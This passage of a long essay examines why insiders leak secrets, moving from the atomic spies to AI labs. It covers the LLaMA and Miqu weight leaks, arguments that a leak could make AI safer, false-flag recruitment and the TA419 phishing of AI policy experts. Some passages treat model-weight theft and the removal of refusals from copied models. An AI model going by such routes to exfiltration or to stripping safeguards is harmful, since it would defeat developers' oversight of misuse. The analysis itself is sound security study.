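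Those notes don't prove who got the money. They record $30 for Mazerall, who had no direct contact with a Soviet officer and denied being offered anything. Lunan denied taking any money or passing it on. The Commission found Mazerall more believable and considered whether Lunan had kept Mazerall's share. An officer who had to account for cash to Moscow could also have written down payments he never made.

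The Commission was not a court, and the government had given itself power to hold people for questioning under whatever conditions a minister chose. Courts later acquitted several of the people the Commission named. The Commission also tended to see the study groups as a means of turning members into spies, although by its own account the groups were far more widespread than the espionage network. Most members never spied, and those who did may have been unusually willing from the start. The testimony of Mazerall and Willsher is more persuasive than the Commission's general theory, because both described hesitating and explained why they went ahead.

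### Communism, open science and the balance of power

Communism, a belief in open science and a fear of a nuclear monopoly are separate beliefs, and each would lead a person to act differently. Accounts of the atomic spies often treat them as one outlook.

A communist who thought the Soviet Union was building a just society had a reason to help that country in particular, for as long as he trusted it. Fuchs fits this description best. He stopped passing information some months before the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. If he had only wanted to end the American monopoly, he would have had no reason to stop while the monopoly still existed.

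Someone who thinks science belongs to everyone should want discoveries published, or at least exchanged. Secretly giving them to one government that shares little in return doesn't achieve that. Mazerall's question about reciprocity shows he saw this problem. For him and Boyer, the ideal of open science seems to have made it easier to say yes to people they already trusted, but it doesn't explain why the information went only to the Soviet Union.

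A person could share secrets to create a balance of power without admiring the country that receives them. The argument is that a state with the only atomic bombs can threaten or attack others without fear of retaliation, while two states that both have the bomb each have a reason to hold back. A person who believes this might help whichever rival is weaker, and should stop once the two are roughly equal. Hall's later explanation comes closest to this view. The Nation lists the physicists Niels Bohr, Leo Szilard and Joseph Rotblat among those who also worried about an American monopoly after the war. Bohr urged President Roosevelt to share information, which was lawful and left the decision with an elected government.

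The journalist Dave Lindorff argues in his book *Spy for No Country* that Hall was right, because he and Fuchs ended the American nuclear monopoly and so created the mutual deterrence that has prevented nuclear war. ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) presents the book sympathetically. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and deterrence is a serious explanation for that.

The spies' contribution is harder to establish. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that spying had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, and General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the Manhattan Project, each thought that Fuchs alone might have saved the Soviet Union a year. On those figures, it would probably have had a bomb by about 1951 anyway. Any credit the spies deserve for deterrence, and any blame for what the Soviet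 Union did with its bomb, therefore covers only the time they saved. The end of the American monopoly also did not bring immediate restraint, since Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South within a year of the first Soviet test.

At 19, Hall could only guess how two governments would behave, and nobody could check his reasoning because he had told almost no one. Even someone who accepts the argument for a balance of power can object to one employee deciding the matter in secret.

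### Approaches that failed

Some approaches failed. In the best-known case, by Oppenheimer's later account, his friend Haakon Chevalier, who taught French literature at Berkeley, told him in the winter of 1942–43 that a chemical engineer, George Eltenton, could get technical information to Soviet scientists. Oppenheimer refused, although several of his relatives and friends were or had been communists and he had supported many of the same causes. Left-wing sympathies were therefore not enough to make someone spy.

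But he waited until August 1943 to report it. He then gave army security officers Eltenton's name, but told them a story that he later admitted was false. He didn't name Chevalier until December. The episode was one reason he lost his security clearance in 1954.

The Canadian network also hoped to recruit two colonels, whom it called Jack and Dick. Neither was a communist. Soviet officers knew them socially and planned to learn about their finances, families and politics through ordinary conversation. In their notes, the officers had not settled whether belief or money would work better. One colonel told the Royal Commission that he and his wife had only been trying to make the visitors feel at home in Canada, and added, "but I am cured". The effort came to nothing, but neither man can be said to have refused, because there is no sign that anyone asked either of them for a secret.

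The Commission was struck that none of the party members or sympathisers whom senior communists had approached reported it. Those who described struggling with their consciences never mentioned having considered doing so. The Tesla employee who turned down a million dollars told his employer straight away, but he had no loyalty to the recruiter. Someone who gets the same request from a friend, or from a person who shares their politics, may refuse and still protect whoever asked. An employer that counts only reported approaches will therefore tend to miss those that rely on belief or friendship.

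### How few became spies

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that about 200,000 people worked on the wartime project. Fuchs, Hall, Nunn May and Greenglass were one in 50,000 of them. But most of the workforce could not have given away much, because they did not know they were working on a bomb or lacked the training to explain it. The committee thought that only a few hundred could have supplied sweeping information of vital importance. If that means about 300, then Fuchs, Hall and Nunn May were one in a hundred of that group, which is still a small share but far more worrying than one in 50,000.

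These are only the known spies. The committee's study did not name Hall, and historians have since identified others. Some suspicions remain unresolved. Bruno Pontecorvo, a physicist who had worked with Nunn May in Canada, disappeared to the Soviet Union with his family in 1950. The committee listed him with the spies but admitted that he might not have passed on anything before he fled. Pruitt, writing for History.com, says officials suspected the chemist Clarence Hiskey but did not want to arrest him for fear of exposing the project. Hiskey refused to answer questions before Congress and went back to teaching.

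The spies were also few compared with the people who shared their beliefs. Officials thought the United States still had tens of thousands of communists in 1951. Fuchs's convictions may explain why he spied, but they would have been a poor way to identify him beforehand. The committee denied that scientists were more open to communism than other people. It thought physicists were so prominent among the spies because they understood the most valuable secrets and so drew the attention of Soviet intelligence.

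### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nunn May could tell himself that he was helping an ally that was doing much of the fighting against Hitler. An American AI researcher who spied for China today could not use that excuse, because China and the United States are rivals.

AI researchers also have no equivalent of the Communist Party of the 1940s, which brought sympathetic people together, taught them to keep secrets, and had organisers who could tell Moscow who was ready to spy. Strong views about openness or the dangers of AI spread through professional and online communities, but there is no public evidence that a foreign government controls those communities or uses them to select spies. Without such an organisation, a recruiter would have to find believers one at a time and would know less about them.

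The Manhattan Project was a secret wartime state programme. Even its existence was worth reporting to Moscow, and a worried scientist could not discuss it in public. Publishing the bomb's design in 1944 would have informed Germany and Japan as well as the Soviet Union, so a scientist who wanted to help only the Soviet Union had to do it secretly. AI companies advertise their models, and their employees can resign, criticise their employer or work for someone else. An AI researcher who fears a monopoly and wants power spread more widely can argue openly for publishing methods or releasing models, and has less reason to turn to a foreign intelligence service.

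That fear could still return strongly if a researcher came to believe that one company or country was about to gain an irreversible lead. If governments also took control of the leading projects, stopped publication and made it hard for AI staff to leave, their position would be much more like Hall's.

Young people with extensive access are already common in AI. Hall was a teenager when he reached Los Alamos, and Greenglass learned far more there than his job required. An AI engineer in their twenties may know a training method that took years to find but fits into a few sentences. Background checks reveal less about people that young because their records are short. But the checks of the 1940s also failed when information was available. Hall's sympathies were obvious, and the British government knew of a Gestapo report naming Fuchs as a communist, although it could not verify the report.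 Rejecting everyone with such views would have kept out both men, and probably Oppenheimer too.

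## Openness and fear of AI as reasons to leak

Many AI researchers hold beliefs that could make breaking confidentiality feel right, even without a political party to organise them. Some think research should be open to everyone, and some think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. These beliefs often conflict, because many people who fear AI want its most powerful methods kept secret. Either belief can motivate a leak, and a foreign intelligence service could try to exploit either one.

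### How AI research became less open

Modern AI developed through shared work, with researchers in universities and companies posting their papers online, often with the code. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design OpenAI later used for its GPT models. When OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015, it promised that it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world.

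OpenAI became less open in stages. In its 2018 charter, it said that it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. In 2019 it held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for about nine months because it feared misuse. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method. Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, told The Verge that the earlier approach had been a mistake, saying "Flat out, we were wrong" (quoted in Fortune, 2023). He expected everyone to see within a few years that releasing powerful AI openly was unwise. Most of the first reactions to GPT-4's closed release were negative, according to a copy of the interview at downes.ca.

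Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules. Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report that the laboratory was delaying certain papers by six months and requiring researchers to get several approvals before publishing. The stated aim was to keep a competitive edge, which may annoy a believer in open science more than a safety reason would. In Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, one current DeepMind researcher says, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now." A former researcher complained that the company had come to care more about products and less about the public good.

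The Financial Times spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Their views may not be typical, since people with complaints are more likely to talk to a newspaper. They told the newspaper about a policy that frustrated them, which is very different from handing over the research itself.

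The best-known survey on the subject suggests that most AI researchers want openness with limits. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. A strong majority thought institutions should review research for possible harms before publishing it. Respondents also reported little trust in Chinese technology companies and in national militaries. The survey predates ChatGPT and is weak evidence about staff at any one company, but it counts against the idea that a researcher who favours openness would be happy to help a foreign state.

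### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for the weights, and Meta granted access case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link on the anonymous message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

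The leaker was probably an approved applicant. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn, found that the leaked files contained a working link to Meta's server, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker. He doubted that a Meta employee was responsible and thought the company could trace the link to a person. The leaker does not seem to have explained their reasons in public. They may have believed in openness, wanted to impress other users, or enjoyed causing trouble.

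Presser's motives are clearer. He told his followers about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He was at a party at about two in the morning, but he went down to the basement and spent 90 minutes setting up another copy. He assumed that thousands of people then downloaded the models, which he found "very gratifying". He also expected the benefits of spreading AI to outweigh the harms by at least ten to one, and he looked forward to people being able to run a capable chatbot on their own laptops, outside any company's control.

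He seems to have acted out of conviction, excitement and pleasure at being useful, and nobody had to pay him. But he had no authorised access to LLaMA and was passing on something already public, so his account is more useful for explaining why a leak spreads quickly than why an insider would start one.

Meta asked websites to take down the files, but it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and said it would continue its open research (Fortune, 2023). In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (US Senate, 2023). They accepted that open models help outside researchers find flaws and can stop a few companies from dominating the field, but complained that Meta had done little to assess what would happen if LLaMA spread. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message posing as someone's son in need of money,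 while LLaMA wrote one.

The following month Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially. Some supporters of open models credit the leak for this, but Meta might well have done so anyway, because its chief AI scientist had already argued that open models were key to the company's commercial success.

### The Miqu leak

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model named "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The same day, an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan. People soon noticed that it used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company, and that it performed unusually well. According to The Decoder, it matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest open model, in most early user tests.

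Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak a few days later. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, he blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The files were a quantised copy, meaning someone had shortened the model's numbers so it would run on less powerful computers. Mistral had marked the model so that copies could be recognised. Mensch said it was an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2 to start working quickly with selected customers. On the page where the leaked model appeared, he suggested that the poster might consider giving Mistral credit, but did not demand the model's removal.

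The only public explanation of the leaker's motive is that they were "over-enthusiastic", and it comes from someone with a reason to play down an embarrassing loss. The word could describe someone who believes AI should be open, or an excited engineer who wanted others to try the model.

Hugging Face users argued about the leak in a thread called *Ethical issue(s)*. One wanted the site to remove Miqu out of respect for Mistral's earlier open releases, and warned that tolerating leaks would discourage companies from sharing models there. Most others disagreed. One called the leak "a digital middle finger" to the idea of companies keeping such technology locked away, and another promised to upload the files again if anyone deleted them. Several were plainly joking. The thread is good evidence that a leaker can expect praise, though here it came from people who had risked nothing themselves.

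### What the leaks have in common

Neither case shows that a foreign intelligence service was involved. Both leakers seem to have come from outside the company that built the model. They had permission to use it and made it public, apparently without being paid, so money does not easily explain either leak.

The Meta and Mistral leaks are weaker evidence about the people who build the most advanced models today. Both companies already favoured openness, so a leaker could feel they were only going a little further than their company had. Meta had presented LLaMA as "further democratizing access" to AI research, according to CyberScoop. Neither model was the most powerful of its time. An employee who copied the weights of a closely guarded model would risk prison and would find it harder to believe that the employer didn't mind.

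A foreign state can download a publicly leaked model without recruiting anyone. But everyone else can download it too, so the state gains no exclusive advantage, and the developer learns that its secret is out. An intelligence service would usually prefer a source who keeps quiet and goes on supplying material. A committed believer in openness is poorly suited to that role because they object to secrecy.

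Companies still have to trust many people who do not work for them. In April, Fortune (2026) covered a report that a group had gained unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies so that they could strengthen their security. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through a supplier's systems. David Lindner, a security executive, thought thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Nobody reported that the group had copied the model's weights. As with LLaMA and Miqu, the weak point seems to have been outside the developer's own staff.

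### Openness as a reason to change jobs

A company can lawfully appeal to openness by letting its researchers publish. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business outlet 36Kr, Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing papers and releasing models, and that technical people feel a sense of achievement when others follow their work. He saw open source as more cultural than commercial, and thought it made a company attractive to talented people.

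That claim is believable, especially to a researcher whose employer has just delayed their paper by six months. Publishing gives researchers a reputation they keep when they change employers, while secret work may bring a large salary but little recognition outside the organization.

The evidence that openness draws people to DeepSeek from abroad is thin. In April 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, examined the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, so DeepSeek built its team largely from people already in the country. Openness may have helped it compete with other Chinese employers, but so may good pay, plenty of computing power and the chance to do ambitious work when young, and the study can't separate their effects.

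Hiring someone this way is not espionage. Such employers should reduce the pressure to leak, because a researcher who cannot bear secrecy can work for one of them instead.

### Could a leak make AI safer?

Fear of AI could push an employee further than a belief in openness, because the stakes seem so much higher. A person might reason as follows:

1. Advanced AI could kill a great many people or give its owners unchecked power.
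2. My employer is making this more likely, by moving too fast or by getting too far ahead of everyone else.
3. Managers have ignored warnings, and outsiders know too little to step in.
4. Giving outsiders what I know would reduce the danger.
5. The danger is great enough to justify breaking a contract or the law.

A person can accept the first step and still reject the conclusion. If mistakes with AI could be disastrous, a mistaken leak could be too, and no one can take back copied weights. The second and third steps depend on what one employee can see. An engineer may know about a failed safety test without knowing that another team has fixed the problem or that the company has told a regulator. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which has three main versions.

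A researcher might leak to end a monopoly. If one company or country alone controls a very powerful AI, it may be able to dominate everyone else, and giving a rival the same technology would restore some balance. Theodore Hall later gave a similar explanation for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The fear of concentrated power is reasonable. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Sutskever accepted that open models prevent power from concentrating in the hands of those who build them, but thought it would be irresponsible to release very powerful future models.

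Secretly helping one foreign government is a particularly bad way to spread power. It creates only one more powerful owner, which may be less accountable than the first and which the leaker cannot control. Publishing the weights would avoid favouring one government but would also give them to criminals. The developer could no longer watch for misuse, withdraw access or fix a dangerous fault in the copies, and the new owners could train the model further to remove its refusals.

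An employee may leak to expose unsafe work, such as when a company has hidden a dangerous test result or misled the public about its precautions. Disclosure lets regulators investigate and customers apply pressure. This is the most convincing reason to leak, and it requires only evidence of the danger. Training details would add little, and the model's weights would rarely be necessary.

Wanting to expose a company's conduct is a poor reason to go to a foreign intelligence service. An official, a court or a newspaper can make a company answer for what it has done. A foreign service has good reason to keep the information secret, both to use it and to protect its source, so the person who leaked it may not get the exposure they wanted.

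The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He thought it would be good for developers to be open about their safety work and goals, so that outsiders could help and keep watch. But he thought openness about source code, scientific methods or capabilities could make competition between them more dangerous.

A researcher who fears AI might leak in the hope of ending a race by removing the advantage of winning it. A company might spend less on racing ahead if it expected rivals to obtain its methods anyway. A leak might also alarm the public, or persuade two governments that neither can win and that they should negotiate.

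*Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a simple mathematical reason to expect the opposite. In their model, each team has a skill level *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Suppose the leading team has a skill of 0.8 and its only rival, which skips safety altogether, has 0.2. The leader can choose a safety level just under 0.6 and still win, with about a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If a leak raises the rival's skill to 0.6, the leader has to cut its safety level to just under 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to about 80 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration of how a smaller lead leaves less time for precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the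 danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

The model assumes that safety always slows a team down and that the teams cannot make a deal. A leak that led rivals to negotiate could help, but it is hard to see how one employee could arrange that or know that the governments would choose to do so. Giving one government a better AI model is at least as likely to encourage it to try to win. A leader who had been thinking of slowing down would have a new reason not to.

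Fear of AI is therefore a weak argument for spying, but it could still persuade someone. An employee who believes time is running out may be as isolated as Hall was, because confidentiality rules make it hard to check their reasoning with a friend.

### Why such beliefs suit a false-flag approach

A recruiter for a foreign government can avoid most of these objections by claiming to represent a safety charity, a university project or a group of open-source developers. The target may already think such people should have the information, so the recruiter does not have to ask the target to change sides.

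A recruiter can also learn many AI researchers' views on openness and risk from what they say in public. AI safety is an international field with many young organisations, so an unfamiliar name does not necessarily look suspicious. Researchers often ask strangers to comment on a draft or explain a result, and a false-flag approach could begin with the same kind of request. The employee might think of what followed as peer review or whistleblowing.

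The cases of John Herbert King and Kathleen Willsher suggest that people can leak secrets while mistaken about whom they are helping. There is no public case of a state recruiting an employee of a leading AI company in this way.

The disguise can fail. Someone who gives material to an open-source group will expect the group to release it, and someone who reports a danger will expect a warning or an investigation. If nothing happens, they may start to ask questions. Another warning sign is a request that doesn't fit the stated purpose, such as when a group concerned about a failed safety test asks for the code that makes training cheaper.

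### The TA419 campaign

A hacking campaign in 2026 used the first part of this method, a false but respectable identity. In *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), the security company Proofpoint attributes the campaign to TA419, its name for a hacking group it considers aligned with China's interests. In February, the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and emailed an AI policy analyst at a US think tank. The email asked for feedback on the military use of Anthropic's AI model Claude, a subject of public controversy at the time.

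Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026) reports that in July the group impersonated Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and then Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. The group invited some targets to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" and asked others to contribute to a Senate committee's report on export controls and supply chains for AI.

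The first emails contained no harmful links. If a target replied, the group sent a link to a fake file-sharing page built to capture the person's login, because the hackers wanted to get into email and document accounts. There is no sign that they were trying to recruit spies, and their targets worked on AI policy at think tanks, universities and law firms, not on building models. Proofpoint thinks the likely purpose was to help Chinese intelligence understand American AI policy. Proofpoint analyst Mark Kelly, quoted in ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials*, describes this as an extension of the group's usual interest in defence and foreign policy.

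Hackers have also targeted people at AI companies. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reports that fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organisation received emails designed to infect their computers. Proofpoint linked that campaign to a different group, and its targets included OpenAI employees.

TA419 evidently expected AI experts to answer a request for their opinion if it appeared to come from Anthropic or a former White House official. Such a request appeals to public spirit, but also to ego, since a place on an advisory committee is flattering. The campaign is therefore better evidence that false identities are useful than that spies are exploiting fear of AI.

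Proofpoint advises people who receive an unexpected invitation to confirm it with the supposed sender through a separate channel. This would expose someone pretending to be Parker, but not a front organisation whose staff answer the phone and lie only about who pays them.

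## Patriotic and diaspora appeals to researchers abroad

Governments can also appeal to researchers abroad as members of a nation. A recruiter may tell a Chinese-born engineer in California that the country where they grew up needs their skills, and that at home they could run a laboratory instead of working in someone else's. Recruiters rarely rely on duty alone. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a study of scientists of Chinese origin in the United States, lists fast-growing research spending, social prestige, attractive pay and capable collaborators as the reasons people have gone back.

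This appeal falls between ideology and ego in the MICE framework. Attachment to a homeland is a belief, but it doesn't require a political theory or even approval of the government. A patriotic researcher may dislike their country's leaders and still want its industry to catch up, whereas Klaus Fuchs stopped helping the Soviet Union when he lost confidence in its policy. The wish to be needed, and honoured for coming back, belongs to ego. China's state talent programmes offer that honour formally. According to *How Does the Chinese Government Select and Funding High-Level Talents?*, a place on one works as an honorary title that marks a scientist's standing and strengthens their drive to achieve.

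### From the Thousand Talents Plan to Qiming

China was recruiting its scientists abroad long before it competed with the United States over AI. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019) dates the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Hundred Talent Program to 1994, and an education ministry scheme for short working visits by Chinese expatriates to 1996. The central government launched the Thousand Talents Plan at the end of 2008 to bring back academics, executives and entrepreneurs. A branch for scientists under 40, the Young Thousand Talents programme, followed in 2010. Local governments then set up their own schemes, according to *The Evolution of China's Foreign Talent Policy*.

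By 2015 the main plan had attracted 5,208 people, according to a Chinese ministry figure that Khang (2025), of the security company Strider Technologies, cited in testimony to a US commission on China. The ministry stopped publishing totals around 2017.

China stopped promoting the plan while US authorities were investigating scientists, then quietly revived it two years later under another name, according to a Reuters investigation carried by the Taipei Times (2023). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the main replacement, Qiming, or "Enlightenment". People familiar with it described typical signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. Qiming covers sensitive fields such as semiconductors. It does not publish the names of the people it selects, and central government websites do not mention it.

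Local funding can be much larger. Wenzhou, a city in Zhejiang province, may invest up to 200 million yuan in one expert under the province's Kunpeng Plan, including start-up funding and housing. Huzhou, also in Zhejiang, pays employers up to 1.5 million yuan when the Qiming talent program accepts a candidate they recommended. One headhunting firm promised "diamonds, bags, cars and houses" to anyone who recommended a successful applicant. A researcher who gets an unexpected message about a job in China is therefore probably hearing from someone who wants a commission. But an intelligence officer posing as a recruiter would not stand out among the many private recruiters who write to researchers.

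Strider Technologies' *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes a proposal for Beijing's city government to start a "New Thousand Talents Program" for 1,000 top scientists in AI and other fields, mostly from the United States and Europe. Strider sells protection against this kind of recruitment, so its account needs independent confirmation.

### What the programmes offer and demand

The National Natural Science Foundation of China, a state research funder, publishes the terms of its award for young scientists overseas in *国家自然科学基金优秀青年科学基金项目（海外）项目指南* (2026). The award provides 1 to 3 million yuan over three years, and winners choose their own research direction. Applicants must have a doctorate and have been born in 1986 or later. They should normally have spent at least three years in a formal post at a well-known university, research institute or company laboratory abroad. Foreigners of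 non-Chinese descent may apply. Winners must resign from their overseas job and work full time in China for at least three years.

Many AI company researchers would meet those conditions. SRIAS, a Shanghai institute that works on robots, self-driving vehicles and drones, invites people to apply for the award through it in *Join us! Apply for the NSFC Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas)* (2026). Applicants have to show achievements that experts in their field recognise, and someone from a secretive company might be tempted to describe confidential work, although nothing in the NSFC guide calls for applicants to bring an employer's secrets.

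Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023) reports that the Thousand Talents Plan often allowed or even encouraged recruits to keep their US posts while also working in China. The Young Thousand Talents programme required them to move full time. Holding both posts carries a much greater risk, because a person with two employers can keep bringing new material from one to the other, while someone who has left an American laboratory can take what they remember.

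### Where lawful recruitment ends

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which leads US counter-intelligence, set out the official American view in *Safeguarding Academia*, published in August 2025. The agency accepts that joining a talent programme is not in itself illegal, but warns that participants may break the law if they hide the affiliation, misuse grants, violate export controls or steal trade secrets.

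James Lewis, a physicist at West Virginia University, signed a Thousand Talents contract in 2017. The Chinese Academy of Sciences promised him a salary of 600,000 yuan, a living subsidy of 1 million yuan and a research subsidy of 4 million yuan. In return, he agreed to spend at least nine months a year in China for three years, publish in good journals and train students. He asked his university for leave from teaching to care for a newborn child, then spent nearly the whole semester in China on full pay from the university. He pleaded guilty to fraud.

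Charles Lieber, a nanoscientist who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, had a three-year contract that paid up to $50,000 a month and provided about $1.5 million for joint research at a university in Wuhan. In 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to federal authorities about the contract and failing to report income. In April 2025, after serving his sentence, he openly took a full-time post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen.

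NCSC claims that such programmes "reward individuals for stealing proprietary information". Its two detailed cases don't support this, because no court found that Lewis or Lieber had passed on secrets. Both contracts paid for ordinary scientific work, and the men committed their crimes by deceiving their employer or their government. Lieber's case also shows that a talent programme can attract someone outside the sponsoring country's diaspora.

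| What the researcher does | Usual position in US law | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resigns and moves, leaving confidential material behind | Lawful, within export controls | The move that the NSFC award requires |
| Takes a second post in China and tells the employer and funders | Lawful if they permit it | Possible under many Thousand Talents contracts |
| Takes a second post and lies about it | May be fraud or a false statement | Lewis and Lieber |
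| Takes an employer's secrets to help win funding or start a business | Theft of trade secrets, and economic espionage if meant to benefit a foreign government | Linwei Ding, whose theft convictions stand |

Export controls can make it unlawful for a researcher to take a job abroad, even openly. Since October 2022, US rules have restricted American citizens and permanent residents from helping to develop advanced chips in China. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also excludes people in "malign" talent programmes from federally funded research. A country of concern, such as China, sponsors these programmes and sets conditions like keeping the contract secret or handing over intellectual property without permission. An AI company that takes no federal research money has to rely mainly on employment contracts and trade-secret law.

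### Who accepts

The best evidence about who responds comes from *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* (Shi, Liu and Wang, *Science*, 2023), which covers the programme's first four cohorts, from 2011 to 2013. Shi, Liu and Wang compared scientists who accepted an offer with scientists who turned one down. They also matched each person who returned with a similar scientist who stayed in academia abroad, and compared what the two published afterwards.

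China's Young Thousand Talents programme offered researchers a tax-free personal payment of 500,000 yuan and a start-up grant of 1 to 3 million yuan. According to Inside Higher Ed, a study of the programme covered 339 researchers who accepted and 73 who refused. Those who refused had been publishing more, at 2.93 papers a year against 2.39, but the difference in independence was much larger. SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a Stanford summary of the study, reports that 89 per cent of those who refused already had a faculty post abroad, compared with 14 per cent of those who accepted. Those who refused also had research grants averaging about $30,000 a year, compared with about $4,400 for those who accepted.

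After moving, the returnees published 27 per cent more than their matched peers. They were last author, the position that usually marks the head of the laboratory, on about 2.4 times as many papers. When Shi and colleagues accounted for funding and team size, this ratio fell to 1.4, so most of the improvement apparently came from having money and staff.

The researchers used career, grant and publication records, which do not measure how patriotic anyone felt. But nearly everyone in the study was Chinese, so nationality cannot explain why some moved to China and others stayed abroad. Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* notes that few non-Chinese scientists took part, although the programme was open to them. A tie to China seems to have affected who would consider the offer, and a lack of funding and independence affected who accepted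 it.

Doubts about working in Chinese science deter some researchers. Yanbo Wang, who co-wrote the study, told Times Higher Education that China would probably have to improve its academic environment broadly to attract the very best, according to Inside Higher Ed. A Thousand Talents returnee interviewed by The World of Chinese said that in many places funding "could be withdrawn at any time". Researchers who accept an award don't always move to China. Officials in Zhuji, a small city in Zhejiang, reported more than 200 applicants for talent programmes in 2022, but only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had returned to China.

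These findings are less certain for AI companies because the study covered academics before the AI boom. The returnees did particularly well in chemistry and the life sciences, where a young scientist needs a laboratory and a large team. An AI researcher needs computing power, and 3 million yuan buys very little of it by the standards of a leading company. The AI researcher most similar to these returnees is probably someone like Ding, who was comfortable but had no project of his own. A researcher who already directs a team and has plenty of chips would gain less by moving.

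### How many stay in the United States

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the most useful figures on retention. It builds on the Global AI Talent Tracker, a study by the Paulson Institute's think tank MacroPolo of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these researchers, 29 per cent took their first degree in China and 20 per cent in the United States. American institutions employed or were training 59 per cent of the group, and 27 per cent of those researchers had a first degree from China.

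One hundred of the authors had a Chinese first degree and worked or studied at a US institution in 2019. When Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up again in 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three were at institutions elsewhere. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier found, using data up to 2018, that nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. Years of political tension do not seem to have changed this pattern much for people already established there, although in a sample of 100, ten moves to Chinese organisations would be compatible with a true rate of 6 or 17 per cent.

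The flow of newcomers looks weaker. When MacroPolo repeated its count with NeurIPS 2022, nearly half the authors had studied in China as undergraduates. The share at US institutions had fallen to 42 per cent and that at Chinese institutions had risen to 28 per cent. More of China's best AI researchers seem to be staying in China from the start. One explanation is that, as MIT Technology Review (2024) reports, elite researchers generally want to work where the field is moving fastest, and China now has more such places.

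In a June 2026 update to its study, the Hoover Institution examined 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could trace, 53.5 per cent had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Among those who had worked or studied in more than one country, 70.3 per cent ended up in China, and time spent in the United States did not predict who stayed there.

The 70.3 per cent figure is not a general rate of return, because the sample mostly leaves out people who stayed away. Someone who left China and never worked with a Chinese company would be unlikely to appear on a DeepSeek paper. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in America and looked at where they went, which is the better way to measure how many leave. The Hoover study is more useful for showing how DeepSeek built its team, and it suggests that China needs returnees less than it once did.

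### Researchers who moved openly

Some of the best-known returns happened openly. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, left Princeton for Tsinghua University in 2004 and trained many of China's leading computer scientists. In 2024 President Xi Jinping publicly praised his patriotism, a kind of recognition few employers can offer.

Song-Chun Zhu, an AI researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, moved to Beijing in 2020 to run a new state-backed institute for general AI. He has said China offered him resources he could never have had in the United States. He favours systems that learn from little data, an approach most large American companies were not pursuing. His reason fits the pattern Shi and colleagues found, even though he was already a full professor.

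Yang Zhilin studied at Tsinghua and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. Sheehan and Zhuang report that he returned to China in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models and has raised more than a billion dollars. The chance to found a major AI company is enough to explain such a move without any talent award. Of the ten returnees in the Carnegie sample, two founded companies, two took leading roles at technology giants and five became professors. They left for jobs with authority, which an intelligence service cannot easily give a researcher who stays abroad.

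### Appeals by other governments

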